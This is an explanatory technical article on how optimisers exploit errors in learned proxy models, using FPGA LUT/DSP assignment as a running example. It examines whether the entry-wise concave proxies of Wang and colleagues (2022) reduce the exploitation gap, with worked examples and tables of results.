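# Learned proxy objectives under optimisation: how well they generalise, and whether smoother proxies help

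## What a learned proxy is and how an optimiser exploits it

A learned proxy is a model, usually a neural network, that predicts a score that would take too much time or money to measure for every candidate. Engineers and scientists fit the model to measurements they already have and then look for the candidate with the best predicted score. They do this when designing drugs, proteins, materials and chips, where one true measurement can take a laboratory experiment or hours of simulation. Developers do much the same thing when they train a language model against a reward model, which is a proxy for human preferences. Engineering papers often call the proxy a "surrogate". In offline optimisation, the search has a fixed dataset and gets no new measurements.

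A candidate can score well because it is good or because the model's prediction is wrong, and an optimiser that uses only the score cannot distinguish the two cases. The harder it searches, the more of the model's errors it finds. One proposed remedy is a smoother proxy, because predictions that change gradually should have fewer narrow, spurious optima for a search to find.

### The running example: a circuit

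A field-programmable gate array is a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It can perform a multiplication on a digital signal processor (DSP), a small dedicated arithmetic unit, or on look-up tables (LUTs), small memories that store the results of logic functions. DSPs are usually scarcer, so a designer wants to use few LUTs while staying within a limit on DSPs. Wu, Xie and Hao (2021) posed the problem in this form in *IronMan*, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) also studied it in *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation*.

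Let C be the circuit, a graph whose nodes are additions and multiplications. Let X be an assignment, a string of zeros and ones in which 1 puts an operation on LUTs and 0 puts it on a DSP. The true objective f(X; C) is the number of LUTs in the finished circuit, and g(X; C) is the number of DSPs. The task is to find the X that minimises f while keeping g within the limit. When there is only one circuit, we write f(X) and g(X).

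Fifty multiplications allow about 10¹⁵ assignments, and the designer can't work out the resources an assignment uses by adding a fixed amount for each multiplication. Wu and colleagues give the example of a loop with eight multiplications. With all eight on DSPs, the loop uses 8 DSPs and 100 LUTs. Marking three of them for LUTs gives 3 DSPs and 1,461 LUTs, marking four gives 2 DSPs and 1,741 LUTs, and marking five gives 2 DSPs and 1,742 LUTs. The fourth multiplication therefore adds 280 LUTs, while the fifth adds one. To get the real numbers, the designer has to run synthesis software, which turns the program into a circuit layout and can take hours per assignment.

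### Fit, optimise, pay the true cost

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes the usual method, which starts by fitting a proxy f̂ to past pairs of solutions and costs, typically by minimising the average of (f̂(X) − f(X))². For the circuit problem, Wang and colleagues had 8,000 such pairs, from 40 circuits with 200 already synthesised assignments each.

Proxies of this kind can be accurate. Wu and colleagues' proxy was off by 7.4 per cent on average for the LUT use of synthetic circuits and by 9.2 per cent for real ones, while the synthesis tool's own quick estimates were off by 122 and 92 per cent. The proxy also returns a prediction within a second. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Intelligent4DSE* that, because of this speed, searches over circuit designs now often use learned predictors instead of the slow tools.

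The second step is to search for an assignment X̂ with a low f̂. Any search method will do, such as simulated annealing, a genetic algorithm, gradient descent, or a second neural network trained for the purpose. The third step is to run synthesis on X̂ to find f(X̂), the true value of the objective. Some systems synthesise a short list of candidates. The system in *Enabling Automated FPGA Accelerator Optimization Using Graph Neural Networks* (2021) sends its ten best-scoring designs to the real tool and adds the results to the training data, including those for designs that the proxy had wrongly favoured.

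Kumar and Geng (2021), in *Designs from data*, point out that beating the best recorded design usually means moving at least somewhat away from the data, even though staying close might seem safer. They explain that this can work when the cost is a sum of separate parts, because the data may contain the best setting of every part without containing them all together, and a model that has learned the parts can combine them.

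The drawback of optimising a learned proxy is distribution shift, which means that the solutions the optimiser reaches differ from those in the training data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes this shift as directional, because the optimiser tends to select points that are rare in or absent from the training data and where the prediction error happens to be favourable.

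In *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2021) designed chips to run each of nine machine-learning applications as fast as possible. When they optimised an ordinary proxy with no safeguards, many of the top designs had predicted running times far below the real ones. They then simulated the 256 designs that the proxy ranked highest and kept the best. For two of the nine applications, even that design was slower than the best one in the training data. In the worse case, it took 1,140 milliseconds, compared with 780 for the best training design. For the other seven applications, the unguarded proxy did find an improvement.

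### When the constraint is learned too

In the circuit problem, g takes as much work to evaluate as f, so the designer fits a second proxy ĝ for DSP use and requires ĝ(X) to stay within the limit. The optimiser can then exploit ĝ by finding a solution X̂ that only looks feasible, with ĝ(X̂) within the limit but g(X̂) over it. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) calls a solution "ground-truth feasible" if it satisfies the real constraint as well as the learned one.

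Small errors matter more in a constraint than in an objective. Using DSPs saves LUTs, so the assignment with the fewest LUTs tends to use every DSP that the constraint on ĝ allows. If ĝ is one DSP too low there, the circuit does not fit, whereas an error of one LUT in f̂ would hardly matter.

Ovalle and colleagues tested this on the design of a chemical reactor that had to deliver a minimum product flow. They solved 100 versions of the problem with several kinds of learned constraint, aiming for at least 90 per cent of the solutions to be truly feasible. None of the standard methods, which rely on a single fitted model, reached that target.

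*Enabling Automated FPGA Accelerator Optimization Using Graph Neural Networks* describes a similar case in circuit design. Its system uses a classifier to screen out designs the synthesis tool cannot handle, and the search proposes only designs that pass. The search rounds added 324 designs to the database, and 82 of them, about a quarter, turned out to be invalid. That is still a large improvement on the initial database, where about three quarters were invalid.

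### The exploitation gap is not the test error

The exploitation gap is how much better the chosen solution, X̂, looks on the proxy than it is on the true objective. For a cost, the gap is the true cost minus the predicted cost, f(X̂) − f̂(X̂). For a reward, it is the predicted reward minus the true reward. Test error is the proxy's average prediction error on fresh data drawn in the same way as its training data, whereas the gap concerns only the solution the optimiser picks.

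Here are two invented proxies for the LUT use of five assignments.

| | True LUTs | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment 1 | 1,500 | 1,590 | 1,500 |
| Assignment 2 | 1,550 | 1,640 | 1,550 |
| Assignment 3 | 1,600 | 1,690 | 1,600 |
| Assignment 4 | 1,700 | 1,790 | 1,700 |
| Assignment 5 | 1,900 | 1,990 | 1,450 |
| Average error | | 90 | 90 |
| Optimiser's choice | | Assignment 1 | Assignment 5 |
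| True cost of the choice | | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Exploitation gap | | −90 | 450 |

Both proxies are off by 90 LUTs on average, about 5 per cent. Proxy A has the same error on every assignment, so their order is unchanged and the optimiser finds the best one. Proxy B is exactly right for four of the five assignments, but its error on the fifth leads the optimiser to choose that assignment, which is the worst.

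In practice the bad case is much rarer than one in five. That makes it harder to notice, but it can still do harm because the optimiser only has to reach it once. If assignment 5 turned up once in a million random draws, it would add almost nothing to the test error, and a test set of 800 assignments, the size Wang and colleagues used for their circuit proxies, would miss it more than 999 times in a thousand.

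Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, proved that the toy table is not an isolated case. For any level of overall fit short of perfect, some proxy achieves it and still ranks the worst candidate first. They also found the effect in real models. They fitted two linear models by the same method to predict how well different settings of a classifier would perform. The models overrated 24.7 and 25.2 per cent of randomly drawn settings by more than a fixed tolerance, so they looked nearly identical by the usual check. But when Ma and Zhao picked each model's top scorer from pools of 1,000 random draws, it was never an overrated setting for one model and always one for the other.

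The same thing happens in physical engineering. *HFORD* (2026), a study of tiny on-chip inductors, calls it an "optimization illusion" when a search meets its target on the proxy but misses it badly in a full electromagnetic simulation, even though the proxy did well on held-out data. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* that a proxy has to be reliable on the solutions the optimiser visits, which average accuracy does not ensure.

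The gap shows how much the proxy overestimated the chosen solution, but not how good that solution is, which matters most to a designer. In another experiment by Ma and Zhao, a proxy fitted only to the worse half of the candidates predicted a score of 0.43 for its choice, but the true score was 0.34. That gap equals 22 per cent of the range between the worst and best candidates. The shortfall against the best available candidate was larger, at 38 per cent of the range.

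### Optimisers that learn

Simulated annealing and genetic algorithms start a new search for every circuit. A learned optimiser is instead a model that takes a circuit C and directly outputs an assignment, written A_θ(C), where θ denotes the model's adjustable weights. Training adjusts θ to minimise the average, over many circuits, of f̂(A_θ(C); C) plus a penalty for breaking the learned constraint. The proxy's score is the only feedback during this training, which uses no correct answers and no synthesis runs.

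The attraction of such a policy is its speed. Wu and colleagues trained one for 9,000 practice rounds on 1,125 combinations of circuit and DSP target, scoring each round with their proxy. It then handled a new circuit in seconds, while annealing and genetic search took hours on average. A language model trained against a reward model is also a learned optimiser, with the prompt in place of the circuit and the answer in place of the assignment.

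Systematic errors in the proxy matter more when an optimiser is trained on many problems. Suppose the proxy underestimates the number of LUTs needed for 32-bit multiplications by 20 per cent on every circuit. A search that starts afresh on each circuit may or may not exploit this error, and carries nothing over to the next circuit. For a learned optimiser, every training circuit with wide multiplications pushes the weights in the same direction. The model therefore learns a general rule, "put wide multiplications on LUTs", and applies it at the first attempt to circuits it was not trained on. Averaging the results over many test circuits will not remove the error, because it has the same sign on all of them.

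A long search on a single circuit is probably more likely to exploit errors that occur only on that circuit. A learned optimiser uses one set of weights for all circuits, so it has little room to store such errors, and it makes a single pass without searching for them. So although learned optimisers are better placed to exploit errors that repeat across circuits, they do not necessarily exploit a proxy more in total.

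### What "smooth" can mean

Three different properties go by this name, and a function can have one without the others.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its value can change per unit of distance in its input. It is 3 for h(x) = 3x and 1 for h(x) = |x|, even though |x| has a sharp corner at zero. The function √x has no finite Lipschitz constant on the interval from 0 to 1, because its slope grows without limit as x approaches zero.

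**Bounded change of slope.** The slope may be large, but its rate of change must be bounded. The function x² meets this condition because its slope, 2x, grows at a constant rate of 2, even though the slope itself has no upper limit over the whole line. The function |x| does not meet it, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

**Flatness around an optimum** is a local property that describes how little the value rises a short way from the minimum. A step of 0.1 away from zero raises x² by 0.01 and 100x² by 1. The same step raises x⁴ by only 0.0001, so x⁴ is flatter still around zero, yet its slope at x = 10 is 4,000. Some researchers also measure flatness in a model's weights, by how much its error grows when the weights change slightly. This differs from flatness in the solution x.

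A function defined only on assignments of zeros and ones has no slope in the ordinary sense. One way round this is to measure the distance between two assignments by the number of entries that differ. The other is relaxation, which lets each entry take any value between 0 and 1, optimises over those values, and then rounds each one to 0 or 1.

A smooth proxy can be inaccurate, because the true objective may be rough. In the eight-multiplication loop, neighbouring assignments differed by 280 LUTs in one place and by a single LUT in another. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that small design changes altered the running time of their chips sharply in some regions of the design space and hardly at all in others. A proxy too smooth to fit such jumps will miss real improvements as well as spurious ones.

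### Convex costs and concave rewards

A function is convex if, between any two points of its graph, it never rises above the straight line joining them. For example, x² is convex, but (x² − 1)² + 0.3x is not, because it has one valley near x = −1 and a shallower one near x = 1. A search that only moves downhill can get stuck in the shallower valley. This can't happen with a convex function, because every local minimum is also a global minimum.

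If f is convex, then −f is concave, and minimising f gives the same solution as maximising −f. A result about convex costs is therefore also a result about concave rewards, with the same exploitation gap.

Convexity is also separate from smoothness. The function 1000|x| is convex but steep, with a sharp corner at zero, while sin x is not convex, though its slope is gentle and changes gradually.

The 2022 conjecture concerns a cost function that is entry-wise concave, meaning that it is concave in each variable when all the others are fixed. A one-variable example is x(1 − x), which peaks at one half and, between 0 and 1, is lowest at the two ends. A fraction can therefore always move to one of the ends without raising the cost, which makes the shape useful for rounding. But entry-wise concavity does not limit the slope, and the kind of guarantees that hold for convex functions, the easy case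 for minimisation, do not carry over to it.

### What would count for or against the conjecture

Wang and colleagues conjectured that entry-wise concave proxies, which looked smoother to them than unrestricted ones, may therefore generalise better, and they left the question of generalisation outside the scope of their work. "Generalise" could mean a lower test error or a smaller exploitation gap, and the two can part ways, as the table of assignments showed. A fair test compares a smoother and a less smooth proxy on the same data and reports both quantities along with the true value of the chosen solution. The possible results bear on the conjecture differently:

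- If the gap shrinks and the true value improves, the conjecture has its best support, above all when the two proxies have similar test errors.
- If the test error falls and the gap does not, the proxy generalises better to data like its training data, but the optimiser gets no benefit from it.
- If the gap shrinks and the true value gets worse, that counts against smoothness as a remedy. A proxy that predicts the same average cost for every assignment is perfectly smooth and has a gap of about zero on average, and it is useless for choosing anything.
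- If the true value improves while the gap stays put, the likelier explanation is that the new shape made the search or the rounding easier.

The optimiser and the length of the search have to stay the same throughout, because a weaker search also produces a smaller gap.

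## The 2022 conjecture and the experiments behind it

Wang and colleagues state the conjecture in one sentence of a paper about a different problem. They wanted to use gradient descent to train an optimiser whose answers are strings of zeros and ones, and their main result is about turning fractions into such strings. The conjecture appears in a passage on earlier remedies, such as conservative objective models, which train a proxy to score unfamiliar solutions lower. The only support they cite for the conjecture is a picture of a small example. They designed their experiments to compare optimisation methods, so the results are only indirect evidence about the conjecture, and some tables in the appendix are more informative than the main ones.

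### From fractions to an assignment

Gradient descent makes small changes, so it can't be applied directly to variables that must be either 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore use relaxation, in which the optimiser A_θ outputs a fraction for each operation in the circuit. Together these fractions form a soft solution, X̄. An entry of 0.7 has no physical meaning, but a neural network can take 0.7 as input just as it can take 1.

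In training, the predicted cost and the penalty for breaking the constraint add up to the proxy loss

L(X̄) = f̂(X̄) + β ĝ(X̄).

Wang and colleagues rescale the DSP proxy ĝ so that an assignment stays within the limit exactly when ĝ is below 1. The penalty weight β is larger than the true cost of any valid assignment.

For a new circuit, the trained optimiser outputs a soft solution, and a rounding procedure goes through its fractional entries one at a time. It computes L with each entry set to 0 and then to 1, leaving the others unchanged, and keeps the value that gives the lower loss. A circuit with 100 operations needs 200 evaluations of the proxies and no synthesis. The method builds on an earlier one by Karalias and Loukas, whose guarantee requires drawing and evaluating many random assignments, which is impractical when each evaluation is slow.

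The proxy can mislead the learned optimiser on fractional inputs. Its training data contain only zeros and ones, because nobody can synthesise a circuit in which an operation is 70 per cent on LUTs. An ordinary network fitted to such data can predict almost any value for the fractions in between, and the optimiser trains entirely on those fractions. It may settle on a fractional solution with a very low predicted objective value but no good assignment nearby.

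### Why rounding cannot raise the predicted cost

Entry-wise concavity removes this danger. As one entry varies from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed, an entry-wise concave function never falls below the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Its value at 0.6 is therefore at least 0.6 times its value at 1 plus 0.4 times its value at 0. This weighted average can't be lower than the smaller of the two end values, so at least one end value is no higher than the value at 0.6.

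Take an invented proxy with two entries and no constraint:

f̂(x₁, x₂) = 6 − 2x₁ − x₂ + 6x₁x₂

It predicts a cost of 6 for the assignment (0, 0), 4 for (1, 0), 5 for (0, 1) and 9 for (1, 1). It is linear in each entry when the other is fixed, so it is entry-wise concave. Suppose the optimiser outputs (0.6, 0.6), where the predicted cost is 6.36.

1. Setting x₁ to 1 gives 7, and setting it to 0 gives 5.4. The starting value is their weighted average, 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5.4 = 6.36. The procedure keeps x₁ = 0.
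2. With x₁ = 0, setting x₂ to 1 gives 5 and setting it to 0 gives 6. Again 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. The procedure keeps x₂ = 1.

The result is (0, 1), and the predicted cost has fallen from 6.36 to 5. Rounding each fraction to the nearest whole number would have given (1, 1), with a cost of 9. The same argument works at every step for any number of entries, rounded in any order, so the proxy loss of the final assignment X̂ never exceeds that of the soft solution.

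This also holds for a constrained problem if ĝ is entry-wise concave too, because L then is as well. If the soft solution has a loss below β, so does the rounded one. Costs are never negative, so the rounded solution's penalty term βĝ(X̂) is also below β. Therefore ĝ(X̂) is less than 1, and the assignment satisfies the constraint.

In the example the procedure missed the best assignment, (1, 0), because the theorem compares the rounded solution only with the soft one. If the soft solution is poor, the guarantee is weak. *Smoothing Binary Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry-wise affine function as the expected cost when each entry is set by tossing a separate biased coin, with the fraction as the probability of a 1. When every fraction is one half, this is the plain average over all assignments, so the theorem promises only a solution no worse than the average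 random one. *Controlling Continuous Relaxation for Combinatorial Optimization* (Ichikawa, 2023) reports that a related solver often produces values near one half, and that existing rounding methods, including this one, often lose their robustness then.

The theorem needs concavity because the task is to minimise. A function that is convex in an entry can dip between 0 and 1. For instance, (x − 0.5)² is zero at one half and 0.25 at both ends, so rounding would raise the cost. (Convex neural networks, which force the opposite shape on a proxy, serve other purposes.)

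The search can still get stuck, because entry-wise concavity does not make a function convex. The two-entry example has low points at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a predicted cost of 6 halfway between them. A search that moves only downhill can end at the worse of the two. Liu and colleagues show that an entry-wise affine function has the same minimum over all fractions as over zeros and ones, but that it is generally not convex and remains hard to minimise.

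### The proof assumes a perfect proxy

The argument so far concerns predicted costs. The last line of the proof replaces f̂(X̂) and ĝ(X̂) with the true f(X̂) and g(X̂), which Wang and colleagues justify by assuming that the networks have learned the objective and the constraint perfectly for every assignment of zeros and ones. This assumption makes the exploitation gap zero for every such assignment, so the theorem does not address exploitation. If the true cost of (0, 1) in the example were 8, rounding would still lower the predicted cost from 6.36 to 5, but the true cost of the rounded solution would be 8.

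A weaker guarantee holds when the proxy is imperfect. Suppose f̂ is wrong by at most ε for every assignment, and leave out the constraint. Then

f(X̂) ≤ f̂(X̂) + ε ≤ f̂(X̄) + ε.

The first step uses the error bound and the second uses the theorem. The exploitation gap is at most ε. If the search finds the assignment with the lowest predicted cost, its true cost is at most 2ε above the true optimum, because the chosen assignment's true cost can exceed its predicted cost by up to ε, and the best assignment's predicted cost can exceed its true cost by up to another ε. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the search finds the assignment with the lowest predicted cost, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between their solutions and the optimum is unclear.

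The value of ε must be at least as large as the worst error over all assignments, which the test error does not measure. Entry-wise concavity does not make ε smaller.

The learned constraint is even more fragile. Suppose ĝ is wrong by at most ε_g and neither proxy is ever negative. A loss below β then guarantees only that g(X̂) is below 1 + ε_g, so g(X̂) may still exceed the limit. The assignment is certain to be valid only if the loss is below β(1 − ε_g).

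When the limit is 19 DSPs, each DSP counts for 1/20 in the rescaling that Wang and colleagues use. An error of one DSP then means ε_g = 0.05, so the guarantee requires a loss below 0.95β. An assignment predicted to use 19 DSPs incurs a penalty of 0.95β even before its LUTs are counted. An error of one DSP therefore voids the guarantee for every assignment that the proxy places exactly at the limit, where the best ones tend to be.

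### The affine and concave networks

How much does the shape restrict a proxy? At the zeros and ones, not at all. Wang and colleagues prove that for any function of zeros and ones there is an entry-wise affine function with exactly the same values at those points. With two entries it is

h(x₁, x₂) = h(0,0)(1−x₁)(1−x₂) + h(1,0)x₁(1−x₂) + h(0,1)(1−x₁)x₂ + h(1,1)x₁x₂.

Each product equals 1 at its own assignment and 0 at the other three. The function stays entry-wise affine whichever four numbers one inserts, even if they are wildly wrong. The same holds for n entries and 2ⁿ terms. Any protection a concave or affine proxy offers against spurious optima at real assignments must therefore come from something else, such as the limited size of the network.

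A limit of that kind is unavoidable, because no one can store 2ⁿ terms for a real circuit. The design that Wang and colleagues propose starts with a graph neural network, which computes a description of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. It reads the circuit without the assignment and outputs three kinds of coefficient, which then combine with the assignment as follows:

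φ(X̄) = W + Σ U_v X̄_v + Σ Q_vu X̄_v X̄_u

The first sum runs over the nodes and the second over pairs of connected nodes. The result φ is a list of numbers, each linear in every entry separately. The affine proxy is a weighted sum of these numbers. It can represent the joint effect of two neighbouring operations but not of three or more.

The concave proxy adds one more step:

ĥ(X̄) = b − Σ w_k ReLU(φ_k(X̄)), with every w_k ≥ 0.

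ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying it to a linear function gives a convex function. The minus sign makes this concave, and nonnegative weights keep it concave, so Wang and colleagues reset any negative weight to zero during training. The bends in ReLU let the network represent some effects that involve more than two operations. Wang and colleagues prove that a network of this type can match any costs when there are two entries, but they leave the general case open.

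This formula also limits the proxy's errors in only one direction. The sum can't be negative, so the predicted cost can never exceed b. But it can be as far below the true cost as the weights allow, and an optimiser exploits these underestimates.

The affine proxy does have a smoothness property. With the other entries fixed, it is linear in x_i, and its slope is the value at x_i = 1 minus the value at x_i = 0. In the two-entry example, the slope in x₁ is −2 + 6x₂. When x₂ is 0, the slope is −2, because flipping x₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the cost from 6 to 4. When x₂ is 1, the slope is 4, because the same flip raises the cost from 5 to 9. For fractional x₂, the slope is a weighted average of the two. With more entries, it is a weighted average of the changes that flipping x_i causes across assignments of zeros and ones to the other entries, so it is never steeper than the largest of those changes.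 This gives a Lipschitz bound for each variable, which rules out spikes and pits between the zeros and ones.

But the bound depends on the predicted changes, which may be wrong. If the proxy underestimates one assignment by 450 LUTs and gets all the neighbouring ones right, the affine function contains the whole false dip, with slopes that lead down into it.

Even this bound no longer holds for a concave proxy that is not affine. For example, 1000x(1 − x) is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so flipping x between them does not change its value, but its slope at 0 is 1000. The bends in ReLU also make the slope jump. An entry-wise concave network is therefore not guaranteed to be less steep than an ordinary one, or to have a slope that changes more slowly.

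### The picture behind the conjecture

The picture that Wang and colleagues cite comes from a toy problem with two entries, whose true cost is

f(X₁, X₂; C) = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + a₃X₁X₂ + a₄.

The four coefficients depend on C, a pair of numbers. One network was fitted without restrictions and another with the restricted shape, and the predictions of both were plotted over all fractions between 0 and 1. The restricted network's predictions looked smoother.

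That was close to inevitable, because the restricted network could represent the true cost exactly. The true cost here is entry-wise affine, and according to the appendix, so was the network, which multiplied two linear terms and added a linear layer.

A problem with two entries has only four assignments for each C, at the corners of the plotted square. Any roughness elsewhere in the square is at fractional assignments, which are not real solutions. The plot therefore supports a claim about how a proxy behaves between real solutions, whereas an exploitation gap is an error at a real solution.

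Another experiment in the same paper shows that roughness between the zeros and ones can do harm by itself. The task was to find a graph's largest clique, the largest group of nodes that are all connected to one another. The cost has an exact formula, so no proxy had to be learned. Wang and colleagues compared the entry-wise affine version with one that first replaced every fraction x with sin(9πx/2). The sine is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the two versions agree on every solution made of zeros and ones, but between those points the sine goes through more than two full waves.

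On graphs from Twitter, the affine version found cliques averaging 92.6 per cent of the best size, and the wavy version 76.8 per cent. On synthetic graphs the figures were 78.7 and 70.2 per cent. Generalisation cannot explain the difference, since both objectives were exact when every variable was zero or one. The affine version's smoother surface was easier to search and to round. A concave proxy might beat an unrestricted one for the same reason, even if its errors are just as exploitable.

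### Edge covering, node matching and approximate computing

In each of the three main applications, Wang and colleagues fitted proxies to data, trained a second network to minimise them, and measured the true cost of its solutions on new problems. The competing methods used proxies without a restricted shape. Wang and colleagues made sure that these were at least as accurate on validation data as their own concave proxies, so better validation accuracy can't explain any win by the concave proxy.

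The competing methods also differ in how they treat fractions. Plain relaxation minimises the unrestricted proxy over fractions and then rounds them. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise to the fractions and pushes them towards 0 or 1 during training, so the proxy mostly receives inputs close to real assignments. Reinforcement learning builds an assignment one choice at a time and scores it with the proxy only once it is complete.

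The first application used grids of 16 nodes joined by 24 edges. Each node carried a picture of a handwritten two-digit number. The cost of choosing an edge depended on the product of the numbers at its ends, and the proxy had to learn this cost from the pictures. The chosen edges had to touch every node at least once in the edge covering task and exactly once in the node matching task. Training and validation used 100,000 random examples, and testing used 500 new grids.

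Approximate computing saves energy by doing some arithmetic on low-power units that are slightly inaccurate. Each problem here was a circuit of 15 additions and multiplications. The task was to move at least three, five or eight of these operations to units with a 10 per cent error while keeping the error of the final output as low as possible. Again there were 100,000 training examples, each with a true value averaged over 1,000 random inputs, and 500 new circuits for testing.

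The table gives the average true cost of each method's solutions, so lower is better. The last three columns are for three, five and eight cheap units.

| | Edge covering | Node matching | 3 units | 5 units | 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted proxy, plain relaxation | 68.52 | 429.12 | 3.62 | 6.20 | 11.12 |
| Unrestricted proxy, reinforcement learning | 51.29 | 426.97 | 7.68 | 10.15 | 12.83 |
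| Unrestricted proxy, Gumbel-softmax and rounding | 46.91 | 429.39 | 3.24 | 5.86 | 10.62 |
| Entry-wise concave proxy | 49.59 | 422.47 | 3.18 | 5.13 | 10.17 |
| Entry-wise affine proxy | 44.55 | 418.96 | 3.10 | 5.38 | 10.04 |
| True optimum | 42.69 | 416.01 | 2.77 | 4.74 | 8.56 |

The affine proxy did best on both grid problems, and Wang and colleagues give a simple reason: the true cost is a sum over edges, so it already has that shape. The concave proxy did well on node matching, but on edge covering it lost to the Gumbel-softmax method with an unrestricted proxy. (The appendix lists its edge-covering cost as 52.04 instead of 49.59, which would make the loss larger.)

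The choice of optimiser also mattered most in edge covering. Plain relaxation and Gumbel-softmax both minimised unrestricted proxies and used the same rounding, but plain relaxation ended 61 per cent above the true optimum and Gumbel-softmax 10 per cent above it. Plain relaxation's main problem was probably that it trained on fractions far from 0 and 1, where the proxy's predictions were meaningless. Node matching does not fit this explanation, because the two methods tied there and both restricted proxies beat them.

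### Circuits

For the circuit problem, Wang and colleagues used the 8,000 synthesised assignments mentioned earlier. They tested on 20 new circuits, each with more than 100 nodes, and synthesised the results to measure the true LUT and DSP use. For each limit on DSPs, they ranked five methods by how many LUTs each method needed.

The concave proxy had the best average rank at 2.35, where 1 would mean always coming first. It was followed by Gumbel-softmax (2.87), a genetic algorithm (2.95), reinforcement learning (3.16) and simulated annealing (3.60). Its advantage was largest under tight limits on DSP use. At 40 per cent of the maximum, its average rank was 1.83 and the next best method's was 2.75, but at 60 per cent it came fourth of the five. These ranks don't show how many LUTs separated the methods, and they come from only 20 circuits.

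Wang and colleagues left the affine proxy out of this ranking because it could be much less accurate than the other two. They attributed this to effects in real circuits that involve more than two operations at once. Its inaccuracy is a problem for the idea that smoothness helps, because the affine proxy is the only one of the three with a guaranteed limit on its slope, and it was too rigid to fit the data.

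For a new circuit that really uses 60 DSPs, the lines fitted to predicted against actual DSP use give predictions of about 57.4 for the unrestricted proxy, 57.0 for the affine one and 57.9 for the concave one. All three are too low by two or three DSPs on average, which is the dangerous direction for a constraint. The concave proxy is closer than the unrestricted one by about half a DSP. These lines describe only the average tendency, and the affine proxy's poor accuracy presumably shows in the scatter around them.

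The genetic algorithm and simulated annealing allow a comparison without rounding, because both search the unrestricted proxies using only zeros and ones. Their searches were short. Going by the settings in the appendix, simulated annealing tried only about 700 changes per circuit. The genetic algorithm ran for 100 generations, chosen so that it took about as long as the concave method. When Wang and colleagues gave it 500 generations, its results were comparable to the concave method's.

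That suggests the unrestricted proxy was not much more misleading than the concave one. If it had contained many false optima, a longer search should have found more of them and produced worse circuits. The concave method's advantage was that it found a good answer in a fifth of the time.

### What the appendix reveals about errors

In the appendix's results for approximate computing, the proxy with no restriction on its shape had an average error of 0.10 on training data and 0.19 on test data. The concave proxy had average errors of 0.17 and 0.18.

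This is the closest the paper comes to supporting the conjecture. The unrestricted network's error nearly doubled on new data, while the concave network's hardly changed. But the two were almost equally accurate there, and accuracy on new data is what a user would care about. The concave network's error rose less mainly because it fitted its training data less closely, as less flexible networks usually do whether or not they are smoother.

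Another table in the appendix compares predicted and true costs, averaged over the three settings for the number of cheap units. Plain relaxation found soft solutions with a predicted cost of 4.41, and Gumbel-softmax found soft solutions with a predicted cost of 4.23. Both predictions were impossibly low, since the true optimum was 5.36. After the solutions were rounded, their true costs were 6.98 for plain relaxation and 6.57 for Gumbel-softmax.

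The predictions for the rounded solutions count against reading these figures as a large exploitation gap that the concave proxy reduces.

| | Predicted cost after rounding | True cost | Exploitation gap | Excess over the true optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, plain relaxation | 9.31 | 6.98 | −2.33 | 1.62 |
| Unrestricted, Gumbel-softmax | 7.27 | 6.57 | −0.70 | 1.21 |
| Entry-wise concave | 5.22 | 6.21 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
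| Entry-wise affine | 5.19 | 6.17 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The unrestricted proxies were too optimistic only about fractional solutions, which have values between 0 and 1. For plain relaxation, rounding raised the predicted cost from 4.41 to 9.31, an increase that the theorem rules out for a concave proxy. After rounding, the unrestricted proxies were too pessimistic about the solution.

Only the concave and affine proxies underestimated the costs of real assignments. Their predictions of 5.22 and 5.19 were below the true optimum, so they must have been too low for the solutions chosen. If the errors and costs are in the same units, the concave proxy's gap of 0.99 was more than five times its average test error of 0.18. This is ordinary exploitation, which the restricted shape did not prevent.

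The true costs almost exactly match the averages in the main results, so they seem to include no constraint penalty. If the predicted costs do include one, the gaps for the concave and affine proxies are larger than the table shows, and some of the unrestricted proxies' apparent overestimation of cost is just the penalty.

The restricted proxies led to better circuits, even though the gap between predicted and actual cost was smaller for the unrestricted ones. This is probably because the optimiser on the restricted proxies reached assignments with very low predicted costs, which were generally good, though not as good as predicted. The optimisers on the unrestricted proxies went astray among fractional values and ended up with assignments that even the proxy scored poorly, which kept the gap small.

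The shape of the proxy changed the search, the rounding and the fit to the data at once, so one cannot tell from any of the tables what smoothness alone contributed. Wang and colleagues also do not report any measure of smoothness, such as a Lipschitz constant, for the proxies in the three applications.

Approximate computing would have allowed a much cleaner test with little extra work. A circuit with 15 operations has only 32,768 assignments, and Wang and colleagues had already found the true optimum by trying them all. They could also have scored every assignment with each proxy, picked the valid one with the lowest prediction and looked up its true objective value. Because this requires no search or rounding, any difference between the proxies would have come from their errors at actual assignments.

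### Later work on the method

There appears to be no published test of the conjecture, although several papers have used the method. Wang and Li, two members of the original team, reused the theorem a year later in *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization Needs Meta Learning* (2023). They note that the guarantee applies only if the loss is low for the particular problem being solved, whereas training lowers the average loss over many problems. They therefore train the network to provide a good starting point that one step of gradient descent can adapt to a new problem.

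They prove a version of the theorem for this procedure, assuming that the slope of the loss changes gradually as the network's weights θ change. This kind of smoothness is unrelated to how the cost varies with the solution X. Their experiments, on cliques and two other graph problems, all use exact formulas for the cost, so there is no learned proxy with prediction errors to exploit.

The same is true of the work by Ichikawa and by Liu and colleagues, who use smoothing to make the search easier. Ichikawa adds a term to the loss that at first makes it closer to convex and later drives the fractions to 0 or 1, which removes the need for rounding. Liu and colleagues get a similar effect with penalty weights that adjust automatically during the search.

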